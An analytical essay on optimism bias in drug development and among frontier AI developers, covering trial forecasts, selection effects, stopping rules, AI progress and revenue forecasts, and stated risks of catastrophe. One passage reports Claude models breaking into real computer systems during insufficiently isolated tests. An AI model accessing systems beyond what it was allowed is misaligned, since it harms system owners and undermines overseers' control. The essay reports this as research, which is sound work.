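Researchers planning a phase 3 trial must state how large an effect they expect, because this determines how many patients they need. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) compared these expectations with the results of 359 cancer trials that enrolled about 150,000 patients. Research groups sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute ran the trials, so the comparison covers publicly funded researchers and not drug companies. Only 17% of the trials had effects that matched the researchers' expectations. If the expectations had been right on average, about half the trials should have done at least as well as expected.

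In *'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, Zakeri and colleagues (2018) examined 130 later trials with the same public sponsor. Both teams measured effects mainly by the hazard ratio, the rate of deaths (or of another bad outcome) under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one. A hazard ratio of 0.60 means a 40% lower death rate. The table shows what the median errors would mean for researchers who expected a 40% reduction.

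| Trials | Observed hazard ratio divided by expected one (median) | Change in death rate if researchers expected a 40% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–2006, conclusive result | 1.34 | 20% fall |
| 1955–2006, inconclusive result | 1.86 | 12% rise |
| 2007–2017, significant benefit | 1.07 | 36% fall |
| 2007–2017, no significant benefit | 1.32 | 21% fall |

Zakeri and colleagues conclude that optimism has declined but not disappeared. The rows are not fully comparable, because many of the older conclusive trials showed clearly that a treatment did not help. Luck also helped some trials reach a significant benefit, which brings that group's results closer to what the researchers hoped for. A fairer comparison combines trials regardless of their results. In an earlier version of the newer study, *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, the median ratio was 1.26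 across the 81 trials that reported hazard ratios. The overall median for the older trials must lie between 1.34 and 1.86, so the typical error has probably shrunk. But the share of trials that achieved the expected effect also fell, from 17% to 9.8%.

The effect assumed in a trial plan may not be the effect the researchers expect. Researchers need to observe about 120 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall in the death rate, and about 630 to have the same chance of detecting a 20% fall. A team that can recruit only a few hundred patients therefore has a reason to write down the larger effect, even if it expects a smaller one. Almost two-thirds of the newer trial plans contained no reason for the assumed effect.

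Researchers can also overestimate the benefit of a new treatment by underestimating how well patients will do on the comparison treatment. In preliminary results, *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* found that these patients did better than expected in 33 of 45 childhood cancer trials. The median difference across all the trials was five percentage points.

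### Asking the investigators directly

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, avoided the problem with trial plans by asking for probabilities. They asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely their own trial was to show a statistically significant benefit, recruit as many patients as planned and finish on time, and 740 replied.

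Benjamin and colleagues measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. An investigator who gives a trial a 90% chance of success scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| What investigators forecast | Trials with known outcome | Average forecast | Actual success rate | Brier score |
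|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

On the main question, the investigators' forecasts were no more accurate than always saying 50%, or than giving every trial the historical success rate of about 48%, a simple form of reference class forecasting. They were too optimistic on average, by more than chance could easily explain, but they had some ability to tell which trials would succeed. When one trial succeeded and another did not, the successful one had the higher forecast about three times in four. The investigators' main mistake was overconfidence. More than a fifth put the chance of a significant benefit at 90% or higher, although a typical trial has only an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is designed to find, even if the effect is real.

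Only 17% of the investigators replied, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Some may have felt they should sound confident about their own trial. Their errors about recruitment and timing were much larger than their errors about the treatment, which suggests that they may be more realistic about whether a drug works than about how smoothly their own work will go.

About 78% of the 104 trials had only non-commercial sponsors, such as universities and hospitals, 14% had only commercial sponsors, and the rest had both. So the survey is mainly evidence about academics, who usually have less money at stake than companies but may have a reputation to protect.

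None of these comparisons shows that people who run trials are more optimistic than people who do not. Benjamin and colleagues mention one study that looked for such a difference, in which neurologists involved in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. The analysts who assessed Canadian inventions were also too hopeful, though they had no stake in them. Some of the optimism in medical research may therefore be shared across the field. If so, replacing a trial's investigators with other specialists would not remove it.

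### Why promising phase 2 results shrink

Selection on error would make phase 3 results disappointing even if researchers were not prone to optimism. *Understanding and adjusting the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study* (2020) describes this pattern in early drug trials, as Eliasson and Fosgerau did for transport projects.

Wiklund and Burman, in *Selection bias, investment decisions and treatment effect distributions* (2021), illustrate this bias with an imagined search for a Covid-19 treatment. Researchers test 200 existing drugs on hospital patients, 20% of whom die under standard care. Three-quarters of the drugs do nothing. Each drug gets a phase 2 trial with 50 patients in each group, and only drugs with a statistically significant benefit go on to phase 3. About nine useful drugs and nine useless ones pass.

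Suppose one of the useful drugs truly reduces mortality from 20% to 15%. On average, 7.5 of the 50 patients taking it will die, compared with 10 in the other group, and that difference is too small to be significant. The drug passes only by good luck, and when it does, mortality among the patients taking it averages about 10%, so its benefit looks twice as large as it is. Anyone who plans phase 3 around the phase 2 result will expect too much, even though nobody in this example has misjudged anything.

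Larger trials reduce the problem. In another of Wiklund and Burman's simulations, the average true effect of all the drugs is 1. When phase 2 trials have 20 patients per group, the drugs that pass appear to have an average effect of 2.52, but their true average is 1.42. With 200 patients per group, the apparent average is 1.22 and the true average is 1.14.

Wiklund and Burman also give a rule of thumb for discounting a promising result. If weak drugs are common and strong ones are increasingly rare (an exponential distribution), the corrected effect is approximately

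x − v / m,

where x is the effect observed in phase 2, v is the squared standard error of that result, and m is the average true effect of similar drugs.

Suppose that drugs of some type lower blood pressure by an average of 4 points. A new one lowers it by 8 points in a trial with 50 patients per group, and the standard error is 3 points. The discount is 3² / 4, or about 2.3 points, which leaves an estimated effect of about 5.7 points. With 200 patients per group, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the discount only about 0.6 points.

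The correction changes how large phase 3 needs to be. If the company assumes the full 8-point effect, it will plan for about 74 patients per group to have a 90% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 5.7 points, a trial of that size has only about a 64% chance, and the company would need about 145 patients per group to restore the 90% chance. Overestimating the effect can therefore lead the company to abandon a useful drug, as well as to waste money.

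The same selection affects forecasts of profit. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019), the consultant Gary Summers simulated unbiased forecasts for drugs whose true profits vary greatly. Drugs forecast to be blockbusters, earning at least five times the average profit, were overvalued by about 100% on average. The figure depends on how imprecise real forecasts are, which Summers had to estimate.

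Evidence from real commercial trials supports the same conclusion. Zhan (2024), in *A class of computational methods to reduce selection bias*, notes that several studies of past trials have found smaller effects in phase 3 than earlier results suggested. Wiklund and Burman looked at 1,077 industry-sponsored phase 2 trials and estimated that most had smaller effects than their planners had assumed. The selection just described cannot explain this shortfall, because these drugs had not yet passed phase 2. The planners may have been too optimistic, or they may have chosen their drugs because of lucky laboratory results. But Wiklund and Burman had to infer both the expected and the observed effects from sample sizes and significance levels, and many trials had not reported results, so this evidence is weaker than that from the cancer studies.

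### Young companies with one drug

The people who decide whether to continue may also have their own reasons for wanting a drug to stay in development. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with young ones, which they defined as those with annual revenue of $30 million or less. The young companies usually had no drug on the market and only one or two in development. Guedj and Scharfstein also divided the young companies into those with less than $30 million in cash and those with more.

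| | Established companies | Young companies with little cash | Young companies with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to phase 2 within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of these, moved to phase 3 within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Young companies took drugs from phase 1 to phase 2 more often than established companies did, but their drugs did worse in phase 2. On average, tumours shrank in 12% of patients in established companies' phase 2 trials, 6% in young companies' trials and 4% in trials run by young companies with ample cash.

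Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' incentives. If a company's only drug fails, its managers may lose their jobs, and much of what they know may be useless elsewhere. In a large company, a senior manager chooses among many drugs and has less reason to save any particular one. They represent this with a simple model in which a company continues to phase 2 if

pX − I + b ≥ A,

where p is the chance that phase 2 succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now, and b is the managers' private benefit from continuing.

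Suppose the trial costs $25 million and has a 10% chance of producing a drug worth $200 million. Continuing loses $5 million on average. If the company could instead sell its rights to the drug for $5 million, shareholders would be $10 million better off stopping. The managers will continue if keeping the company alive is worth more than $10 million to them. They probably couldn't raise the $25 million from investors who know the odds, but managers with enough cash don't need to raise it. Guedj and Scharfstein cite a similar finding about oil and gas leases, where companies with spare cash tended to bid more and got less productive leases.

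They also considered whether young companies were sensibly gambling on bigger payoffs. The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the others and aimed at markets of similar size. The few that reached the market averaged $108 million in third-year sales, compared with $204 million for established companies' drugs. This is evidence against that explanation, though it rests on only seven drugs from young companies and 17 from established ones.

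Optimism is harder to rule out. In the example, managers with no private motive would also continue if they believed the chance of success was 15% instead of 10%, and Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that b could stand for overoptimism. The effect of cash does not separate the two explanations, because optimistic managers also need money to act on their beliefs, and sceptical investors could stop them too. Researchers would need to know what the managers believed, for example from confidential forecasts made before phase 2, but Guedj and Scharfstein had only the decisions and the results.

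Low standards for continuing to phase 2 can't fully explain the difference between young and established companies either. A company that continues with more drugs should have a lower success rate in phase 2, but the share of its phase 1 drugs that eventually win approval should not fall. Yet 15% of the drugs from established companies that entered phase 1 eventually won approval, compared with 6% of those from young companies. The young companies may have started with weaker drugs or been worse at developing them.

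### Weaker drugs or lower standards?

In *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), Arora, Gambardella and colleagues tried to separate the quality of a company's drugs from its standards for continuing to develop them. They followed 3,311 projects that began laboratory and animal testing in the United States between 1980 and 1994. They studied the decision whether to start testing a drug on people, which comes earlier than the decision Guedj and Scharfstein studied.

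In their model, a company estimates a drug's chance of approval and begins human trials if it exceeds a threshold equal to the cost of development divided by the value of an approved drug. If trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $500 million, the threshold is 10%. Researchers can infer both the threshold and the quality of the drugs by combining the share of drugs that enter trials with the share of those that succeed. A company with good drugs and a high threshold may start trials as often as one with poor drugs and a low threshold, but more of its trials will succeed.

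| Type of company | Share of drugs entering human trials | Estimated threshold (chance of approval) |
|---|---|---|
| Large established drug companies | 57% | 13% |
| Biotech companies founded before 1988 | 44% | 11% |
| Newer biotech companies | 30% | 3% |

The newer biotech companies started trials less often despite having the lowest threshold, because their drugs were less promising. The evidence that their drugs were worse is fairly strong, but the difference in thresholds could be due to chance. Arora and colleagues therefore offer some evidence that young companies have lower standards, but they also show that comparing failure rates would exaggerate the difference in standards.

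Older biotech companies had standards close to those of established drug companies. They may have learned to choose better, or the less careful ones may have closed, as happened to many overbidders in the laboratory auctions. Arora and colleagues note that the companies that entered early and survived were probably more efficient than the rest.

Arora and colleagues' model cannot detect optimism, because it assumes that every company's estimates are right on average. A company that requires a 13% chance of approval, but gives that chance to drugs whose real chance is 3%, would make the same decisions and get the same results as a realistic company that accepts a 3% chance. Their interviews suggest that both types of company exist. Managers told them that biotech companies tend to take bigger gambles, and that many small companies lack established procedures for choosing between drugs. They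 add that founders may be strongly biased in favour of their own drugs. Limited liability gives small companies a further reason to gamble, as it does contractors close to bankruptcy.

### Discounts and probabilities of success

A company can start correcting its estimates by discounting them. Hampson and colleagues report that other researchers proposed taking 10% off every phase 2 result, based on a small review of Pfizer's drugs. A flat rate is easy to apply but doesn't account for the size of the trial. In the blood pressure example, the appropriate discount was about 28% for the small trial and 7% for the large one.

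Hampson and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug company Novartis, go further and calculate a probability of success for the whole programme. They start with a prior that mixes two possibilities: the drug has little or no effect, or its effect is close to the company's target. They weight these so that the prior matches the historical success rate of similar drugs. For one heart drug, this gave a weight of 23% to little or no effect. They then update the prior with the phase 2 results, simulate the planned phase 3 trials many times and count how often the drug succeeds. Finally, they allow for safety problems, refusal by the regulator and results too weak for health systems to pay for the drug.

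This makes it harder for enthusiastic managers to pick a number they like, but the number still depends partly on judgment. The heart drug's earlier trial had measured a substance in the body, while phase 3 would count deaths and other serious events. Novartis used the opinions of four experts to connect the two, and three of them were on the team developing the drug. They were asked to agree on what an impartial observer would believe, but a panel of outsiders would have been a better safeguard.

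A poorly chosen prior can also make estimates worse. Wiklund and Burman tested a prior that, like the one at Novartis, treats drugs as a mix of useless ones and good ones. When true effects followed a different pattern, the prior sometimes adjusted a modest phase 2 result up towards the good group when it should have adjusted it down. Their simple rule of thumb did reasonably well in the same test.

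### Deciding in advance when to stop

Better estimates do not help if managers ignore them. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that trials rarely succeed or fail outright, and that reasonable people often disagree about what the results mean. Both optimism and self-interest can therefore influence the decision to continue. A stopping rule reduces their influence by specifying which results would end development before anyone has seen the data.

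*Impact of lack-of-benefit stopping rules on treatment effect estimates* describes a two-stage trial. Researchers choose a minimum benefit in advance, such as a death rate at least 5% lower than under standard treatment, and compare it with the results partway through. If the treatment has not reached the minimum, they stop recruiting patients. Otherwise they carry on to the planned end. A manager who still believes in a drug that misses the minimum has to break a written rule to continue, instead of just interpreting an ambiguous result favourably.

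Stopping rules bring back selection on error on a smaller scale, because treatments that pass the halfway check are more likely to have been lucky up to that point. The problem is greater when researchers test several treatments together and keep only the best. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) describes the dilemma as "the better the selection, the worse the bias". The paper reports that in trials that simply stop if the benefit is too small, the remaining bias is usually small, and negligible if the treatment works. Results from patients who join after the check dilute the earlier luck.

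A stopping rule protects against optimism only if it sets a high minimum for the trial result and the company has to follow it. A company that writes its own rule can set a low minimum, and managers with only one drug have the same reasons to do that as to continue after a poor result.

### A regulator that can refuse

Drug companies need regulators' approval to sell a drug, however much they believe in it. In the United States, as Arora and colleagues explain, they must apply to the FDA before testing a drug on people and again before selling it. Wiklund and Burman note that regulators normally want phase 3 to confirm a promising phase 2 result, which greatly reduces the risk that ineffective drugs will reach patients.

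In their Covid-19 example, nine of the drugs that passed phase 2, about half, were useless. At the usual standard of significance, a useless drug has only about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a phase 3 trial. If all nine went through one such trial, the expected number to pass would be about 0.2. The new trial works as a check because it tests different patients, so a drug's good luck in phase 2 does not help it in phase 3.

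The regulator also does not need to know why a company overrated its drug. A well-run phase 3 trial exposes an ineffective drug whether its developers were unlucky, optimistic, dishonest or afraid of losing their jobs, whereas reference class forecasting works poorly when people lie. Frontier AI developers largely lack a comparable check.

Companies rarely apply to the FDA with a drug that has failed phase 3, so the approval rate of 91% does not show that the FDA has little effect. The prospect of refusal also affects earlier decisions. A company that continues with a poor drug will have to pay for an expensive trial that the drug will probably fail, and investors usually bear that loss.

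Patients in the trials are less well protected, because they take the drug before anyone knows whether it works. In the young, cash-rich companies' phase 2 trials, about 96 of every 100 patients had tumours that did not shrink. Regulators can also miss rare dangers. Hampson and colleagues note that phase 3 trials are unlikely to detect rare side effects, even when other evidence suggests a risk. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, there is about an 82% chance that it will kill no one in a trial that gives the drug to 2,000 people.

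## What frontier AI developers believe and how their forecasts have fared

A drug company learns from a phase 3 trial whether it was right about a drug. AI developers do not have to pass an equivalent safety test, but they and others have made many predictions about what AI will do and earn by particular dates, some of which have passed. Claims about technical progress, profit and safety each need separate evidence.

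### Technical progress

Over the past two years, the people who expected the fastest progress have mostly been closest to the truth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) greatly underestimated progress. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

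| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
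| Solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on the first two questions, so the typical forecast was even further off.

Todd's evidence for the last row is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In the 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues, the more hopeful experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and the more doubtful ones gave it 30%. Judged by OpenAI's result, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.49 respectively (lower is better). Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

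A second check, by the research group Epoch AI, covers only forecasts for 2025. They came from 421 people, whom the organisers had recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of machine learning research, too low on tests of hacking and computer use, and too high on a test of fixing software bugs. Within this optimistic group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were no more accurate.

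*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was bolder. It describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a development predicted to take a year would take 16 to 18 months. Even so, Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

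These results resemble the classroom auctions of coins and paper clips, where students undervalued the prizes on average but the winners overpaid. AI forecasters as a group were too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as optimist selection predicts. But they erred less than most people who stayed out, so a policymaker who corrected for the leaders' optimism by trusting outside forecasters would have done worse.

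The scorecards contain less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because most of the answers depended on whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace it had reached in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether it would. Todd says many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so nearly everyone who had predicted it would did well on nearly every question. If it had stopped, the superforecasters might have been the more accurate group.

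Company leaders also had advantages unrelated to temperament. They see models before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on the next one. Epoch AI notes that many companies tune their models to do well on particular tests. Despite high test scores, AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, as most forecasters, including Todd, expected.

Past success may also make insiders too sure of their next prediction. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up AI research and so improve itself faster and faster. He says many insiders bet on AI early and "have been right again and again", but he expects much smaller gains from self-improvement than they do, because people will still have to build the models and divide up resources.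 People whose early bets on a technology succeed may have had good judgment, good luck or both, and Van den Steen's work suggests that they will tend to credit their judgment.

The first measurements support the insiders' forecasts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's test scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and blacked out the evidence METR found most useful. A doubling of speed is also far from the runaway growth some insiders expect.

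### Revenue, returns and share prices

Even people who were bullish about AI underestimated its revenue. The table shows annualised revenue, which is a company's current rate of sales expressed as a yearly total.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| The 421 forecasters: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
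| *AI 2027*: largest company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Epoch AI looked for the source of the first error and found that the survey had given forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters then assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Todd, by contrast, now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

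The companies can lose money despite high revenue, but even a heavy loss can be part of a good investment. Suppose a company spends $10 billion in its first year developing a model, which earns $15 billion the next year after running costs. In that second year it spends $30 billion on a better model, which earns $45 billion in the third year, when it spends $90 billion on another. The company loses $10 billion, $15 billion and $45 billion in the three years, although each of the first two models earns 50% more than it cost. Its accounts for those years would be the same whether the third model goes on to earn 50% more than it cost, leaving the company $65 billion ahead overall, or only half its cost, leaving the company $25 billion behind.

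The return on frontier AI is unknown for the same reason. Much of the spending is recent and is meant to pay off over several years, and nobody knows how long a developer can earn money from a model before a rival offers something better or cheaper. Oil companies had to wait five to ten years to find out what a lease was worth. Returns may also be very uneven, as they were for the Canadian inventors, with one or two companies making a fortune and the rest losing their investors' money.

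A rise or fall in share prices shows how investors' expectations have changed, not whether they were right. Technology shares fell heavily around the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Digital Journal, which linked the fall to fears about AI. The fall shows that investors had become less hopeful, but not that the earlier prices were mistaken.

Investors can be optimists too. Anthropic planned to list its shares in November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio, or about 22 times its annualised revenue in September. If investors want yearly profits equal to 5% of what they paid, and the company eventually keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $350 billion a year, more than five times the September figure. The investors most willing to buy at that valuation are those who find such growth easiest to believe, so they have the same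 reason as the winning bidder for an oil lease to discount their estimates.

### Stated chances of catastrophe

The idea that the boldest go ahead suggests that AI developers should think the technology is safe. Many say the opposite. The estimates below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and from the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

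| Person | Position | Stated chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Up to 20% | Catastrophe caused by AI |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads a safety research team at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
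| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These estimates are for different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable. The people who gave them are not a representative sample either, because alarming estimates attract reporters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, puts the risk at effectively zero. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks.

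The people in the table do not look like optimists compared with other researchers. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, as Fortune (2026) reports. The figure was 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced AI.

Someone who gives a 25% chance of disaster may still be too optimistic about safety, because the true chance could be 50%. But we cannot score such forecasts the way we score revenue forecasts. We would be roughly as likely to have seen no catastrophe so far if the chance over a decade were 10% as if it were 2%. If a catastrophe happens, the score will come too late to be useful.

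Such a person may also overrate her own company. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if her company leads the field and 35% if a rival does, and she considers each equally likely to lead. Her overall estimate is 30%. If the true figure is 30% whoever leads, her overall estimate is right, but she is wrong to believe that her company is safer. This is overplacement without overestimation. Her mistaken belief may be her reason for building the technology, and a survey of overall risk estimates would not reveal it.

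She may also be optimistic about the benefits. A low estimate of the danger is only one way to conclude that going ahead does more good than harm. If stopping would leave the world as it is, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at p should go ahead when

(1 − p) × B > p × H,

where B is the benefit if things go well and H is the harm if they go badly. At 25%, the benefit has to be worth at least a third of the harm. At 5%, a nineteenth is enough. A person who expects AI to end most disease and poverty may therefore go ahead despite a higher estimate of the risk than someone who declines to build it. Optimist selection would then show up in her estimate of the benefits or in the overall balance, and not in her estimate of the danger. She might also think a rival will build the technology anyway, in which case stopping does not avoid the risk.

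### Do developers mean what they say?

Public statements about risk can mislead in either direction. A company that wants investment and light regulation has reason to play down danger. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, describes a shift in the public statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction and urged the US Senate to require licences for AI. By 2025 he was more optimistic in public and told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or only about regulation.

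A frightening estimate can also be good publicity, because it implies that the product is extremely powerful. Axios reports that some people dismissed Hubinger's estimate as marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares. But he also said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

Smaller, more frequent events provide a better test of forecasts than extinction does. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts implied one or two increases, but OpenAI raised all three ratings. Three-quarters of these forecasters thought human-level machines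 had more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as extinction, so even worried people can underestimate how quickly dangerous abilities arrive. But three ratings are a very small sample, and they measure dangerous abilities rather than actual harm.

Anthropic has also revised a reassuring judgment. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It first described these as failures of operations more than of alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that after finding a fourth case, Anthropic put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. One revision does not show that Anthropic is habitually optimistic, and some security experts still see such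 incidents mainly as ordinary security problems.

### Who leaves and who stays

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts received more than 110 million views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him saying he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He also said executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

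Resignations like his can make a company's staff more optimistic on average without changing anybody's mind. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 800 put it at 5%, the average estimate is 10%. The average falls to 7.8% if half of the more worried employees resign, and to 5% if all of them do. The company may mistake this for growing confidence in its safety work. Such resignations would be especially harmful if the people who left were those best able to spot problems.

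Coxon's resignation shows that this can happen, but not that it has changed the average opinion at any company. In the example, the average falls only from 10% to 9.98% when one worried employee leaves. His career also shows that someone who leaves one developer can join another, which changes how worried people are distributed between companies but not how many work in the industry.

Other worried people stayed at frontier companies or joined them. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. That same week Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment methods. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*,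 which warned that AI could advance beyond human control. Their signatures don't show how likely they think this is, or what share of their colleagues agree.

Coxon's account also fits poorly with strong selection by exit. If worried people kept leaving, those who had stayed longest should be the least worried, but TechSpot reports him as saying that senior employees were more concerned. This is one man's impression, though, and senior employees are not necessarily the longest-serving. He also said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought that nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, optimism about safety may be more of a problem at OpenAI, and overplacement more of a problem at Anthropic.

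Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but he is not sure they are a majority. To measure selection by exit, researchers would need to record current employees' estimates and then see who leaves.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers' worries found much less alarm than the resignations suggest. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from researchers who had recently published AI papers. Asked to name their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that could wipe out humanity or do it irreversible harm. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

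In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk. This is limited evidence that the two groups are equally optimistic about extinction, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. On a different question, people who worked for companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This hints at greater optimism in industry, though they may have had risks other than extinction in mind.

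The survey also cannot separate frontier developers' staff from other respondents. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included government employees and people at all kinds of companies. If 50 respondents worked for frontier developers, the 3% figure would represent one or two of them. Even if frontier staff named existential risk three times as often as everyone else, the overall result would hardly change. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and the survey took place more than two years before Coxon resigned.

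Field's survey has more detailed questions but far fewer respondents. He received answers from 111 experts, about a tenth of those he invited. Roughly 66% of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
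| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly less worried than academics on two of these statements and slightly more worried on the third. The survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, so all three differences could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers differed much more from everyone else, perhaps because people who fear AI have more reason to make a career of preventing harm from it. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme. Field did not report separate results for frontier developers, and the industry group was too small to divide further.

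A newer survey suggests that concern has spread. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But this figure covers AI researchers as a whole, so it doesn't show whether those building frontier models hold different views from the rest.

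No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier developers' staff how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposes a survey of researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek as a first step towards a joint pledge to walk out. That suggests no such survey existed at the time.

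The closest substitute is a set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They spoke to 25 researchers, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Most of the seven saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and the former employees were divided. People at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities to join them, which is direct but anecdotal evidence that disposition affects who joins. They also said that seeing rapid progress firsthand had persuaded them, so their beliefs may be a result of the job as well as a reason for taking it.

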